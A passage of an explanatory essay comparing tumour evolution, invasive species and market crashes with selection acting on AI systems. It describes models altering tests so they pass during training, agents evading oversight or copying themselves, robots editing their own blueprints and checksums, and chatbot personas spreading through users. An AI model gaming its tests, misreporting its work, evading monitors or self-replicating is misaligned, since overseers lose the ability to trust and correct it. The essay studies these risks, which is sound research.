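An ability is also easier to acquire when many different mutations can produce it. Bozic and colleagues estimate that mutations at about 600 different positions in a single gene, APC, can disable it and so start a polyp in the colon. Across the whole genome, they count about 34,000 positions where a mutation could act as a driver. About 96 per cent of these are in genes that restrain growth. Mutations disable such genes repeatedly because it is easier to break a gene than to enhance one that promotes growth.

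Nowell already had evidence that tumours converge on similar chromosome changes. In one form of leukaemia, 85 to 90 per cent of typical cases had the same abnormal chromosome. When the disease became more aggressive, nearly every case gained at least one of the same three further changes. In rats, tumours started by a virus tended to gain an extra chromosome 7 first, then 13, then 12. But advanced human tumours of the same type often had very different sets of chromosomes. Tumours are more alike in what their cells can do than in the genetic changes that produce those abilities.

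More striking evidence comes from inside single patients. Gerlinger, Rowan and colleagues (2012), in *Intratumor Heterogeneity and Branched Evolution Revealed by Multiregion Sequencing*, took samples from several parts of the same kidney tumours. In one tumour, different regions had lost the use of the gene SETD2 through different mutations. The same was true of two other genes, PTEN and KDM5C. If the regions had inherited the loss of a gene from one ancestral cell, they would all have the same mutation, so separate branches of the tumour must have lost these genes independently.

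Complex bodies evolved at least seven separate times, in animals, fungi, plants and several groups of algae. Aktipis and colleagues found reports of cancer-like growths across these groups, and in every form of multicellular life they found cells that had stopped doing their specialised work.

### Tumour abilities and the subgoals of agents

Several hallmarks look like the subgoals in the thesis of instrumental convergence, but the resemblance is closer for some pairs than for others.

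Blood supply corresponds well to acquiring resources, because oxygen and nutrients help almost any growing tissue, as money or computing power would help with almost any goal. Growth signals fit less well, because a signal to divide is a permission rather than a resource. A cell with a jammed RAS switch gains no resources and is more like an employee who no longer needs a manager's signature.

Resisting cell death and rebuilding chromosome ends both correspond to self-preservation. Omohundro's chess robot preserves itself in order to win games, but a cancer cell has no further purpose. Lines of cells that die leave no descendants, so the remaining lines are the ones that resisted death. This doesn't require any individual cell to do well, since most of the variants in a tumour perish.

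Of cancer's abilities, evading the immune system is the closest to avoiding oversight, because the immune system finds and removes cells that have gone wrong. AACR's *'Hallmarks of Cancer' Pioneer Douglas Hanahan Tackles Systemic Immunosuppression* (2025) reports a lecture in which Hanahan described tumours that suppress immune responses throughout the body. Immune cells kill the variants they can recognise, and the ones they miss multiply. The tumour does not work out what immune cells look for or behave well until they have gone, as an agent that wanted to avoid oversight could. It has no defence against a new kind of attack unless some of its cells happen to have one already.

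Metastasis somewhat resembles Omohundro's robot copying itself onto other machines, since in both cases the process can continue after one site is lost. Other subgoals on Bostrom's list have no counterpart in cancer. Tumours do not reason, so they cannot improve their reasoning. Bostrom also expects agents to protect their present goals from change, whereas unstable DNA makes a tumour's cells less and less like their ancestors. Most cancers also destroy the body that feeds them, which no agent concerned with its own survival would choose to do.

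A more basic difference is that instrumental convergence is a claim about agents whose final goals differ greatly, whereas tumours have no final goals. In all of them, selection favours the cells that leave the most surviving descendants. The similarities among tumours are therefore weak evidence that agents with different goals would seek the same means. They are much better evidence that a process without any goals can produce something that gathers resources, resists destruction and escapes the system meant to control it.

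### Resistance to treatment

A drug often shrinks a tumour for some months, but then the tumour grows back and no longer responds to the drug. This can look to the patient and the doctor as if the cancer has learned to defend itself.

Biologists settled the corresponding question for bacteria in the 1940s. *Therapy's Shadow* recounts how Salvador Luria and Max Delbrück grew many separate cultures of bacteria and then exposed each one to a virus. If contact with the virus caused resistance, every culture should have had a similar number of survivors. If resistance arose by chance before exposure, most cultures should have had few survivors, but a culture in which the mutation happened early should have had many, all descended from the first resistant cell. They found the second pattern, so resistance had arisen before exposure.

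The same reasoning applies to tumours, because they are so large. Bozic and colleagues put the mutation rate in tumours at about 5 in 10 billion per position in the DNA per cell division. A tumour needs at least 100 billion divisions to reach 100 billion cells, so a mutation at any given position will have occurred about 50 times by then. If a mutation at that position protects a cell from a drug, the tumour probably contains resistant cells before the patient takes the first dose.

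In *The Molecular Evolution of Acquired Resistance to Targeted EGFR Blockade in Colorectal Cancers* (2012), Diaz, Williams and colleagues measured this in patients with bowel cancer. The patients were treated with panitumumab, an antibody that blocks a receptor through which cells receive growth signals. KRAS, one of the RAS switches, lies further along the same pathway, so a cell whose KRAS is stuck in the active state keeps dividing even when the receptor is blocked. The researchers tested the blood of 24 patients whose tumours had shown no KRAS mutation at the start, and found fragments of mutant KRAS genes in nine of them, usually five to six months into treatment. Three of the nine had several different KRAS mutations, so more than one resistant clone had grown in the same person.

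The researchers calculated from how quickly the mutant DNA appeared that the resistant clones already existed when treatment began. The drug killed the clones' competitors, and a mutation that had given them no decisive advantage before now let them survive and grow. The researchers found no KRAS mutations in the other 15 patients, so those tumours may have become resistant in other ways.

Selection does not prepare a tumour for future drugs, so doctors may gain by using several at once. If resistance to each of two drugs requires a mutation at one particular position, the chance that a single cell division produces both mutations is about 2.5 in 10 billion billion, too small to matter even in a very large tumour. The calculation fails if one mutation protects against both drugs, or if doctors give the drugs one after the other, which allows resistance to each to evolve separately. Hanahan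 has suggested, for similar reasons, that treatments should target several hallmarks together. Cell Press describes this as a hypothesis for further research.

### New abilities or redirected ones

Tumours do almost nothing that healthy cells don't also do at some time. This is a serious objection to the idea that selection among cells invents complicated abilities within a few decades. Growing embryos and healing wounds need new blood vessels, and VEGF is the body's own signal for making them. Stem cells use telomerase. White blood cells pass through the walls of tissues every day, and the limit on immune activity that tumours exploit protects healthy organs. Evolution built this machinery over hundreds of millions of years, by selection among whole organisms, and a tumour only has to switch it on in the wrong place or fail to switch it off.

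Much of the evidence supports the objection. Nowell wrote in 1976 that tumour traits mostly seemed to reflect changes in the activity of "preexisting genes", since researchers had found few new gene products in tumour cells. The high share of driver positions at which a mutation merely disables a gene also supports the objection, as does plasticity. *Newly identified form of phenotypic plasticity of cancer* lists three forms of plasticity, which are a return to an immature state, a failure to mature, and a switch to the programme of another cell type. In each case the programme was already in the genome. Cooperation among cancer cells may also reuse existing abilities. In *Principles of cooperation across systems*, Aktipis suggests that cells in advanced cancers may begin to cooperate again, for example by sharing growth factors, but in ways that benefit the tumour instead of the body.

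Selection combines these abilities in one cell. No healthy cell simultaneously divides without a signal, ignores damage to its DNA, attracts blood vessels, hides from the immune system and settles in other organs. A single random event would almost never produce such a cell, but selection can, because each step enlarges the clone and so gives the next step more chances to occur. Resistance mutations can go slightly further than combining abilities, since a small change to a protein may let it work in the presence of a drug that none of the patient's ancestors encountered.

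The objection therefore seems largely right about where the abilities come from, but that does not make them less harmful. Tumours acquire abilities quickly when the parts already exist and only a few controls prevent their use. This gives little reason to think that selection could build the parts themselves within one lifetime.

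## Invasive species: how spread without intent destroys ecosystems

Biologists call a species alien if people have moved it outside its native range, and invasive if it then spreads and does harm. Unlike a tumour, which is limited to abilities already in its host's genome, an invasive species arrives with a full set of abilities that evolved elsewhere over millions of years, and the species it meets may have no defence against them.

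### From arrival to harm

An invasion has four stages: transport, establishment, spread and impact. People supply the transport, sometimes on purpose. Sugar growers brought cane toads to Australia in 1935 to eat the insects in their fields. The brown tree snake reached the Pacific island of Guam by accident, and nobody intended the damage that either species went on to do.

Most arrivals fail. A handful of animals may not find mates, or one bad winter may kill them all. In *The Varying Success of Invaders* (1996), Mark Williamson and Alastair Fitter proposed the "tens rule", under which about a tenth of imported species appear in the wild, a tenth of those establish lasting populations, and a tenth of those become pests, or about one imported species in a thousand. They counted anything from 5 to 20 per cent as a tenth.

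Jonathan Jeschke and David Strayer disputed the tens rule in *Invasion success of vertebrates in Europe and North America* (2005). About half of the fish, bird and mammal species that people had moved between the two continents established themselves, and about half of those spread widely. That is about one in four, whereas two steps of the tens rule would give one in a hundred. The two figures are not strictly comparable, because a species can spread widely without becoming a pest. Records also tend to miss introductions that failed unnoticed, which makes success look more common than it is.

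Some evidence supports the last step of the rule. According to IPBES, the intergovernmental body that reviews biodiversity research, more than 37,000 alien species have become established around the world, and more than 3,500 of them have documented harmful effects. That is a little over 9 per cent, though nobody has studied the effects of many of the others.

Species that invade successfully often do so partly because they have left their enemies behind. The few individuals that arrive bring only some of their species' parasites and none of its predators. Suppose each animal at home leaves one surviving offspring on average, and enemies kill a third of the young that would otherwise survive. Without those enemies, each animal leaves 1.5, and after ten generations the population is 58 times as large. The advantage may not last, and some invaders later decline, but by then they may have spread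 across a continent.

### The speed of a front

*Random Dispersal in Theoretical Populations* (Skellam, 1951) calculates how fast a population spreads by treating animals as particles that wander at random and multiply as they go. The calculation uses the population's growth rate r, measured per year, and its diffusion coefficient D, which measures how quickly the animals scatter, in square kilometres per year. After t years, N₀ animals have become N₀eʳᵗ, and a typical animal is about 2√(Dt) kilometres from where it started.

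The expected number of animals more than R kilometres from the release point is then

N₀ exp(rt − R²/4Dt).

Take the edge of the population to be the distance at which this number falls to one. Setting the expression equal to 1 and taking logarithms gives

R² = 4rDt² + 4Dt ln N₀.

The first term grows with the square of time and the second only in proportion to time, so eventually the first is all that matters. R is then close to 2√(rD) × t, and the front advances at a constant speed,

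v = 2√(rD).

Without reproduction, wandering animals would need four times as long to get twice as far. Reproduction cuts this to twice as long, because the number of animals grows so fast that a few are always far ahead of the rest. Crowding in the areas they have already filled doesn't slow the spread, since its speed depends on growth at the edge, where there is little competition.

Skellam tested this on the muskrat, a North American rodent that began to spread from near Prague in 1905. The invasion started with five animals. According to *Malthusian growth and dispersal in an infinite habitat*, they escaped from a fur farm, but van den Bosch and colleagues say a Czech prince brought them home from a hunting trip to Alaska. Skellam took maps of the muskrats' range in successive years, measured the area inside each boundary and plotted its square root against time. The points lay on a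 straight line, as they should if the front moves at a constant speed. Because a circle of radius R has an area of πR², dividing the slope by √π gives the yearly increase in radius, which *Malthusian growth and dispersal in an infinite habitat* gives as 11.8 kilometres.

A straight line shows that the speed was steady, but not that the formula gives the right speed. A growth rate (r) of 0.5 per year and a diffusion coefficient (D) of 70 square kilometres per year would give almost exactly 11.8 kilometres a year, but so would many other pairs, so r and D have to be estimated from separate evidence. *Diffusion Models* (Sharov, 1995) gives estimates of 0.2 to 1.1 per year for r and 51 to 230 square kilometres per year for D. The predicted speed, 2√(rD), is therefore between 6.4 and 31.8 kilometres a year. Observed speeds in different places ran from 0.9 to 25.4. Sharov considers this a good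 match, but the prediction covers a fivefold range, and the slowest fronts fall well below it.

The formula can also show when a species has spread by more than random wandering. Oaks spread some 600 miles to return to northern Britain after the last ice age, and Skellam used the formula to estimate how far their acorns must have travelled. He allowed 300 generations and a very generous nine million surviving offspring per tree. Even so, the typical offspring had to grow at least half a mile from its parent. Acorns don't fall that far, so he concluded that animals such as rooks must have carried them. Ships, trucks and aircraft now carry many invasive species much farther.

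### Toads that evolved to travel faster

The formula assumes that r and D stay the same, but in Australia's cane toads they have not. *Constructing an invasion machine* (Hudson, McCurry and colleagues, 2016) reports that the front sped up from about 15 to 60 kilometres a year over some 80 years. NESCent's *Rapid Evolution in Cane Toads* gives speeds of 10 and 50 kilometres a year. Because speed is proportional to the square root of rD, the fourfold increase in the first estimate requires rD to rise sixteenfold. If the growth rate did not change, the toads at the front must scatter about four times as far in a year as the early ones did.

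Phillips, Brown and colleagues (2006), in *Invasion and the evolution of speed in toads*, linked the acceleration to leg length. They found that longer-legged toads moved faster and reached new areas first, and that toads at the front had longer legs than those in long-settled populations. Llewelyn, Phillips and colleagues (2010), in *Locomotor performance in an invasive species*, describe later radio-tracking in which toads at the front moved more often, went further each time and followed straighter paths. They also found that toads at the front had more endurance but were no faster over a short distance.

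The toads at the front of the invasion are the ones that travelled furthest, and they breed with each other because no others are there. Their young start from the front and inherit some of their parents' tendency to travel, and the furthest-travelling of those breed together in turn. No toad gains anything by advancing the invasion, and fast toads need not leave more offspring than slow ones over the whole range. They only need to be in the same place. Ordinary selection may also play a part, since the first toads to arrive have the most food to themselves.

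The front probably sped up partly because it reached easier country, since Urban, Phillips and colleagues (2008), in *A Toad More Traveled*, found that the toads' spread was uneven across Australia. The landscape cannot be the whole explanation, because Hudson and colleagues report that the offspring of front toads inherit their parents' rapid dispersal. Stuart, Shine and Brown (2018), in *Proximate mechanisms underlying the rapid modification of phenotypic traits in cane toads*, still described the immediate causes of rapid changes in invaders' traits as unclear.

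### Guam's birds

The brown tree snake arrived on Guam in the mid-1940s. By the 1960s biologists had noticed that birds were disappearing from the south of the island, and by 1985, according to the Ecological Society of America's teaching series TIEE, most bird species were gone or lived only in small, isolated pockets. The snake lives in trees and hunts at night, so few people saw it hunting. The main suspected causes of the decline were disease and pesticides left over from the war.

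Guam's wildlife agency hired Julie Savidge to find the disease suspected of killing the island's birds. *The Disappearance of Guam's Wildlife* recounts how she searched the island's forests and birds with other pathologists and pesticide specialists and found nothing. She then tested whether an introduced snake was responsible instead. *Extinction of an Island Forest Avifauna by an Introduced Snake* (Savidge, 1987) showed that the birds' range had shrunk as the snake's range grew. Savidge also set out funnel traps with live birds as bait. Snakes attacked the bait exceptionally often where wild birds had declined, and hardly ever where bird numbers were stable.

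Neither result comes from a controlled experiment. Snakes that have eaten the local birds may be hungrier and enter traps more quickly, which would exaggerate the difference. But a disease would not explain why places with stable bird populations had so little snake predation, and Savidge (1986), in *The Role of Disease and Predation in The Decline of Guam's Avifauna*, had noted that bird populations on nearby islands remained fairly stable. Together with the failed search for a disease, this makes a strong case that snakes caused the decline. Island Conservation (2025) counts 10 of Guam's 12 original forest bird species as lost and describes the other two as functionally extinct, meaning too rare to play their former role in the forest, which included eating fruit and carrying the seeds away from the parent tree.

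An introduced snake on Guam wiped out native species without starving, because it had other food. The native birds had evolved without such a snake and had no defences against it. But people had also introduced other animals, some from places where they had evolved alongside similar predators. Fritts and Rodda (1998), in *The role of introduced species in the degradation of island ecosystems*, explain that these animals kept up their numbers and fed the snake while the native species died out. They consider this combination of defenceless native species and better-adapted introduced prey common on oceanic islands.

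### A fungus with many hosts

The chytrid fungus *Batrachochytrium dendrobatidis* infects the skin of frogs and other amphibians. The skin thickens and can no longer keep the body's salts and water in balance, and in heavy infections the heart stops. The fungus can travel with the animals, and infected amphibians have turned up in pet shops.

Biologists saw the deaths before they knew the cause. In *Witnessing extinction in real time*, a field researcher describes returning to a protected forest in Central America in December 1996. The habitat was intact and the weather was ideal for frogs, but many that the team caught died in their hands. *Dynamics and genetics of a disease-driven species decline to near extinction* reports that the mountain chicken, a large frog, lost over 85 per cent of its population on the Caribbean island of Dominica in less than 18 months.

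A disease that depends on one host usually loses its hold as that host becomes scarce, because infected animals meet too few healthy ones. The myxoma virus killed most of Australia's rabbits, for example, but not all of them. With several hosts, this brake can fail. Suppose that a frog species would grow at a rate g without the disease, and that the disease adds a death rate m. If only this species carries the fungus, m falls as the frogs become rarer, and the decline stops once m has fallen to g. If other species keep the fungus in the same streams, m stays where it was, and the population follows

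N(t) = N₀e⁽ᵍ⁻ᵐ⁾ᵗ.

With a growth rate of g = 0.2 and a death rate of m = 0.7 per year, a population of 10,000 frogs falls to one in about 18 years. The fungus survives after the last frog dies because it also lives on other species.

*Biodiversity is decimated by the cascading effects of the amphibian-killing chytrid fungus* reports that researchers have found the fungus in 1,375 of the 2,525 amphibian species they have tested. One infected animal is enough for a species to count, so some of the 1,375 may be unable to sustain the fungus. But in South Korea, Brazil and South Africa, it appears to live in amphibians without causing outbreaks. Some strains are also milder than others, and *Batrachochytrium dendrobatidis infection in amphibians predates first known epizootic in Costa Rica* attributes the worldwide die-offs to a single lineage.

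Researchers disagree about how many species the fungus has harmed. In 2011 the Red List of threatened species named the disease as a threat to nearly a quarter of all threatened or extinct amphibians. *Examining the Evidence for Chytridiomycosis in Threatened Amphibian Species* (Heard, Smith and Ripp, 2011) found that researchers had confirmed the disease in only 14 per cent of those species. Assessors had listed it for the rest as a precaution.

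Ben Scheele and colleagues concluded in 2019 that the chytrid fungus had contributed to the decline of 501 amphibian species, 90 of them presumed extinct. They drew on published studies, Red List data and interviews with experts. Max Lambert and colleagues objected in 2020 that the evidence for many of these species was missing or impossible to check. Scheele's group replied that their critics had considered too narrow a range of evidence, and stood by the total. Part of the disagreement cannot be resolved now, because scientists first described the fungus in the late 1990s and some of the species had vanished before anyone could test them for it. The fungus has clearly destroyed whole populations, as on Dominica, but 501 is best read as an informed estimate.

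### The worldwide toll

The 2023 IPBES assessment of invasive species found that they had contributed to 60 per cent of recorded global extinctions of plants and animals, and were the only main cause of 16 per cent. Most of the extinctions they contributed to also had other causes, such as habitat loss. The assessment put the cost of invasive species at more than 423 billion dollars in 2019 and estimated that this had at least quadrupled every decade since 1970. Some of that increase probably reflects better records.

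Invasive species can also kill people in large numbers. The mould that destroyed Ireland's potatoes in the 1840s came from the Americas. About a million people died in the famine that followed, and the island's population has still not returned to its earlier level. The toll was so high partly because millions of people depended on one crop and the British government's relief was badly inadequate.

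### Why early action is cheaper

By Skellam's formula, a population spreading at 11.8 kilometres a year occupies about 440 square kilometres after one year and about 44,000 after ten, an area slightly larger than Denmark. If the cost of clearing land is proportional to its area, clearing it after ten years is a hundred times as expensive as after one. The spread also begins before anyone is monitoring it. Skellam noted that surveys miss a population below a certain density, so the true edge lies beyond the one on the map.

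Eradication also has to be complete. If trappers kill 99 per cent of a population and then stop, the survivors can restore it by multiplying a hundredfold, which takes about nine years at a growth rate of 0.5 per year. Removing the last few animals is slow and costly, and they are harder to find in a larger area.

Muskrats show that timing can make a difference. They escaped from fur farms in Britain, but the government began trapping them in 1932, while the populations were still few and local, and had eradicated them by the end of the decade. In the Netherlands, where muskrats arrived overland and dig into the dykes, the water authorities still employ professional trappers. Britain also benefited from being an island, which kept new muskrats from arriving overland. Eradication has generally worked well on islands. The IPBES assessment counted 1,550 attempts on 998 islands and judged 88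 per cent of the attempts successful.

Keeping a species out avoids the problem, although it is harder to prove that a quarantine worked. Inspectors with trained dogs search cargo leaving Guam for brown tree snakes. A few snakes have reached Hawaii, but no breeding population is known there. The snakes might not have established themselves even without inspections, since most introductions fail. But Hawaii's native birds evolved without snakes, and nobody has found a way to remove the brown tree snake from all of Guam.

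## Whether AI systems undergo selection of this kind

Tumours and invading toads change by selection. The biologist Richard Lewontin listed its three conditions: variation between individuals, some resemblance between each generation and the last, and differences in how well the variants survive or multiply. These conditions don't mention genes or living things, and Dan Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, applies them to web browsers. Users abandoned Internet Explorer as more and more websites failed to work in it, and Microsoft's replacement uses the same underlying technology as its rival Chrome.

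Because so many things meet these conditions, it says little about AI to show that it meets them too. What matters more is which traits help a variant to spread. There are at least four candidates for selection in AI:

| Candidate | What varies | What carries over | What makes a variant spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviours during training | Repeated attempts at a task | The updated model | A high score from the grader |
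| Models in a market | Designs, training and permissions | Reused code, data and methods | Choices by developers, customers and regulators |
| Programs that copy themselves | Nothing, unless copies change | The copied files | Finding computers and avoiding removal |
| Prompts and personas | Wording and style | Pasted text and saved memories | People's willingness to keep and share them |

These processes run at very different speeds. If a variant starts as 1 per cent of a population and gains 10 per cent on its rivals in each generation, it needs about 48 generations to reach half. That takes 12 years for a company that releases four models a year, but 48 updates are a small part of a training run.

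The case for selection is currently weakest for self-copying programs, because a program that copies itself exactly can spread but cannot evolve. The UK AI Security Institute reported in December 2025 that models were quickly gaining the skills needed to copy themselves across the internet but were unlikely to succeed in real-world conditions.

### Competition and selfish AI

Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, is mainly concerned with the market. He expects companies and armies to adopt whichever AI agents work best, and to drop or redesign the others. An agent told not to get caught breaking the law has more options than one that must never break it, so it will sometimes do better. Firms will also remove human checks that cost money and have found nothing wrong for months. A system tied into a firm's daily operations is more likely to still be running in five years than one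 that is easy to switch off.

Selection of this kind does not require an AI to want to survive. Hendrycks calls behaviour selfish if it spreads an AI's information at people's expense, whatever the AI intends. His argument could therefore apply to incoherent AI, since an incoherent system that happens to be hard to remove will persist just as well as a scheming one.

The broad definition also weakens the argument. Hendrycks says that an AI that takes over someone's job is often behaving selfishly. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), which restates his case, also counts AIs as selfish if they help people build more intelligent but less interpretable AIs. Such systems may well spread, but the definition also covers a payroll program that replaces a clerk, which nobody expects to threaten humanity.

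Hendrycks gives some historical evidence that competition can erode safety. The chess computer Deep Blue followed explicit rules that people could inspect. Developers later moved to deep learning, which performs better and works on more problems, although nobody fully understands how these systems reach their decisions. This shows that developers will give up one safety property for performance, but not that they would keep choosing systems that deceive them.

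### Domestication

In *The Selfish Machine?*, the philosophers Maarten Boudry and Simon Friederich object that Hendrycks moves between two meanings of selection. Wolves in a forest and dogs in a kennel both meet Lewontin's conditions, but breeders kill aggressive dogs or stop them from breeding, and after many generations the dogs are obedient. Boudry and Friederich call a population domesticated if people control its reproduction. By this test AI is domesticated, since GPT-4 did not produce GPT-5 by competing with other models in the wild. They add that domesticated AI is not necessarily safe, since people have also bred fighting dogs and may build AI weapons.

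They see no reason why a competitive market must reverse this. Airlines compete fiercely, yet flying has become much safer because passengers and regulators demand safety. Pan Am's security failures before the 1988 Lockerbie bombing contributed to its bankruptcy.

How far this reassures depends on whether developers can recognise a harmful trait. Suppose that the trait gives a variant an advantage a in each generation, and that screening removes a share d of the variants that have it. The odds of finding the trait then change in each generation by a factor of

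(1 + a)(1 − d),

so it becomes rarer only if d is greater than a/(1 + a). With an advantage of 10 per cent, screening has to remove just over 9 per cent of the affected variants each time. That is a modest demand, and it favours Boudry and Friederich. But if some variants show the trait in a form that testers cannot recognise, d is zero for them and they keep gaining 10 per cent, like the tumour cells that immune cells miss.

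Boudry and Friederich argue that an AI that hides its selfishness from the people selecting it must already be selfish, so its deception cannot explain where the selfishness came from. This is a good answer to the story of a scheming AI, but it does not answer the calculation above, in which no variant hides anything on purpose and the testers remove the ones they can recognise.

Hendrycks does not seem to have published a reply. The biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels have since defended a similar conclusion in *Evolvable AI*. They distinguish "breeder" scenarios, in which people set the criteria and control reproduction, from "ecosystem" scenarios, in which selection arises without human direction. They think AI may soon move towards ecosystem scenarios. In a 2026 essay, *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, Boudry quotes and answers their main objections.

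One objection is that farmers select animals for traits that don't affect who is in control, such as the taste of their milk, whereas developers select AI for intelligence. Boudry answers that chess programs have surpassed every grandmaster and are no harder to control than before. The example is weak because a chess program can only play chess, while agents that write software and use computers gain abilities that affect whether people can stop them.

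Another objection is that nobody centrally controls models that anyone can download and modify. Boudry points out that thousands of medieval farmers also bred crops without central control. Having many breeders with different tastes may even make it less likely that all AI systems develop the same dangerous trait. This seems right as long as their tastes do differ. If most users reward flattery, for example, having more users will not reduce that risk.

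In their *Reply to Boudry* (2026), Müller and colleagues argue that breeding can go wrong even under full human control, because testers can judge a complex system only by its behaviour and may miss rare failures. Boudry answers in *What Does AI Want?* that dog breeders knew nothing about genetics either. But an AI model, unlike a dog, can be copied millions of times, which multiplies any rare failure that the tests missed. If a model fails dangerously once in a million uses, 10,000 tests have only about a 1 per cent chance of revealing the failure, while a hundred million uses a day would produce about a hundred failures daily.

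### Feral AI

Both sides agree that AI would be dangerous if it became feral, as animals do when they escape human control and breed on their own. Boudry supports a ban on releasing self-replicating AI agents. Müller and colleagues cite experiments in which models copied themselves without an explicit request, or exploited security weaknesses to do so. They acknowledge that this is not yet evolution, but say it could allow evolution to begin.

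Trying to remove such programs could make the survivors harder to remove, just as antibiotics select for resistant bacteria. Boudry accepts this, but expects a long contest like the one between computer viruses and antivirus software, which has lasted for decades without a catastrophe. He adds that parasites rarely exterminate their hosts and predators rarely kill all their prey. The brown tree snake and the chytrid fungus are exceptions, and many of their victims had no evolved defences against them. Feral AI would be new to everyone, so its effects may be closer to these exceptions than to the usual pattern.

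On the other hand, a reader of Boudry's essay pointed out that feral dogs are not wolves. They keep many of the traits people bred into them. The first feral AI systems would likewise start with the habits they learned in training, and their descendants would lose those habits only if variants without them spread better.

Regulators would need a way to tell when a system is approaching this point. Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, propose an "evolvability risk assessment" that would examine both a model and the whole system around it.

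### What training selects

Selection is already routine in training. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many tasks, a grader scores the attempts, and an update makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. In a simplified version of this process, the odds of behaviour A relative to behaviour B change in each round by a factor of

exp(η × (average score of A − average score of B)),

where η sets the size of the updates. Suppose that a programming model is supposed to repair faulty code, but in one attempt in a thousand it alters the tests so that they pass. If altering the tests scores 1 on average, honest repairs score 0.8 and η is 0.1, the odds of cheating grow by about 2 per cent a round. After about 345 rounds, the model cheats half the time. Nobody chose this outcome, and the model did not need to want it. But if it had never altered a test by chance, there would have been nothing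 to reinforce.

Alex Mallen and Buck Shlegeris (2025) of Redwood Research build a general account on this idea in *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations*. They treat an AI as a collection of patterns of thought that each affect its behaviour in some situations. A pattern gains influence if the behaviour it produces causes training to reinforce it. Very different motives can do equally well in training. A model might pursue high scores for their own sake, or as a way to gain influence later in service of another goal. It might also have several narrow drives that work well together in training without adding up to a single goal.

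A patchwork of this kind would be incoherent, but its errors would be consistently biased. For example, a model might learn to alter tests in one kind of task, to leave out doubts when it summarises research, and to agree with users about their business plans. It would have no overall goal, and it might contradict itself from one conversation to the next. But each habit would have survived because it made the work look better than it was, so the errors would share that bias. Averaging the answers of a thousand copies would not remove it, because every copy would have the same bias. Selection could therefore produce systematic errors rather than random ones, although how harmful they are depends on what the grader gets wrong.

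Boudry thinks that talk of deception is misplaced for language models, because a deceptive gene becomes more common if the deception works, whereas a language model's future does not depend on whether it fools a user. In an essay for Human Progress, he describes current agents as a "hot mess", risky because they are unpredictable rather than because they have plans. His point holds for a finished model that no longer learns. During training, however, a behaviour that fools the grader does become more common, which is the feedback loop that Boudry says is missing.

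Some agents also continue to change after their release. *Your Agent May Misevolve* (2025) tested agents that update their own models, memories, tools or ways of working, and found that each kind of update could make them less safe, even in agents built on leading models. For example, some adopted code from the internet that looked useful but leaked data. *Adapting the Process of Adaptation* (2026) compares natural selection with systems that pass on what they have learned and with systems that also design their own variants. When learning works well enough, each adapts faster than the one before, so agents that improve themselves could also reach the wrong behaviour sooner if their objective is mistaken.

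The computer scientist Joanna Bryson (2025), in *Engineering and Responsibility*, dislikes biological metaphors for engineered systems, because engineers have a responsibility for their products that nobody has for evolution. Her objection is a fair one to the word "selection", since developers write the scoring rules and can change them when they see what the rules reward.

### Personas that spread through users

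In *The Rise of Parasitic AI* (2025), a post on LessWrong, Adele Lopez describes what may be selection outside any laboratory. She studied public posts by people whose chatbots, most often OpenAI's GPT-4o, had taken on a persona during long conversations. The personas claimed to be conscious and often spoke mystically about spirals. Many users then began to post on the persona's behalf, publishing manifestos, demands for AI rights and "seeds", which are prompts meant to bring out a similar persona in someone else's chatbot. Lopez calls the personas parasitic because some users seemed to become delusional while helping them spread.

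If seeds work, these personas meet all three of Lewontin's conditions. Their wording varies, a seed passes some of it on, and people share some seeds more than others. A persona that urges its user to publish will leave more copies than one that doesn't, even if no model aims to spread. The models don't need to be coherent either, because the text carries the persona from one conversation to the next.

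But the personas may be similar simply because the users were mostly talking to the same model, which might produce the same mystical character for anyone who asks it certain questions. Unrelated tumours also come to resemble each other without contact. To separate the two explanations, researchers could give new chatbots seeds from different personas and check whether each seed passes on the peculiarities of its own source. Lopez's cases also come from people who chose to post, so we can't tell from them how many seeds had no effect. The cases are good evidence that a chatbot's persona can lead people to copy it, but weaker evidence that such personas evolve.

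### Direct comparisons with cancer

Writers have used cancer both to warn about AI and to reassure. In the warning, a swarm of robots builds power stations, data centres and more robots. Sooner or later, one robot stops serving the common purpose in a way that the swarm's checks miss. If it can also build robots, its descendants take resources from the rest, as a tumour takes them from a body.

A robot might go wrong because of strange sensory input, hostile instructions, a corrupted blueprint or a chain of reasoning that runs too long. Of these, only the corrupted blueprint works like a mutation. A robot that behaves oddly after reasoning for too long will still build normal robots from the standard blueprint, just as a man with a scar doesn't pass it on to his children. Its error spreads only if it changes the blueprint or influences other robots directly.

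Copying errors are also easier to catch in software than in cells. Boudry and Friederich cite a rate of at most about one mutation per ten billion letters of DNA in each generation, after the cell's own repairs. A computer can check a copied file by comparing its 256-bit checksum, a number calculated from the whole file, with the original's. A random error has about a 1 in 2²⁵⁶ chance of going undetected. But the check gives no protection if a robot has permission to alter the blueprint and record a new checksum. So a robotic cancer is possible but not inevitable, and much depends on who can edit the blueprint.

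Present AI systems are less like tumours than these robots would be. A cancer cell copies itself, whereas a model is copied by people. A mistake made by one copy normally disappears when the session ends, and it reaches later copies only through a lasting record, such as a shared memory, a prompt that people reuse or text that developers use for training. The closest counterpart to a line of cancer cells is therefore a habit or a piece of text that passes through many models. Developers can also delete a faulty model and return to an earlier saved version, which a body can't do, but this doesn't help with text that users have already spread.

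Uncontrolled growth doesn't always win, or there would be no animals. Cooperating cells formed bodies that destroy many cancers before they grow, and these defences evolved through selection among whole animals. Perhaps people can also hold their own against powerful AI by organising themselves better, but they would have to design their defences in advance, because there is no population of civilisations for selection to act on.

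## Market crashes: feedback between automated trading rules

A market can crash without anything copying itself or evolving. Traders and their programs follow rules about when to sell. If those rules trigger sales when prices fall, each sale can lower the price and prompt the next. This happened in the United States over a day on 19 October 1987 and within minutes on 6 May 2010. No inquiry found that anyone had planned either crash.

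### Portfolio insurance

A pension fund may want to limit its losses on shares without giving up its gains. A put option does this by giving its owner the right to sell at a fixed price however far the market falls. In the early 1980s, big funds could rarely buy puts that were large enough or lasted long enough, so advisers offered to copy a put's effect by trading. They called this service portfolio insurance.

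A put gains value when shares fall, and it gains faster the further they fall, because its owner becomes more likely to use it. To copy it, a fund has to keep part of its money in cash and sell more shares at each lower price. In standard option theory, with a floor at price K for one year and an interest rate of zero, the fund should keep a fraction

Δ = N(ln(S/K)/σ + σ/2)

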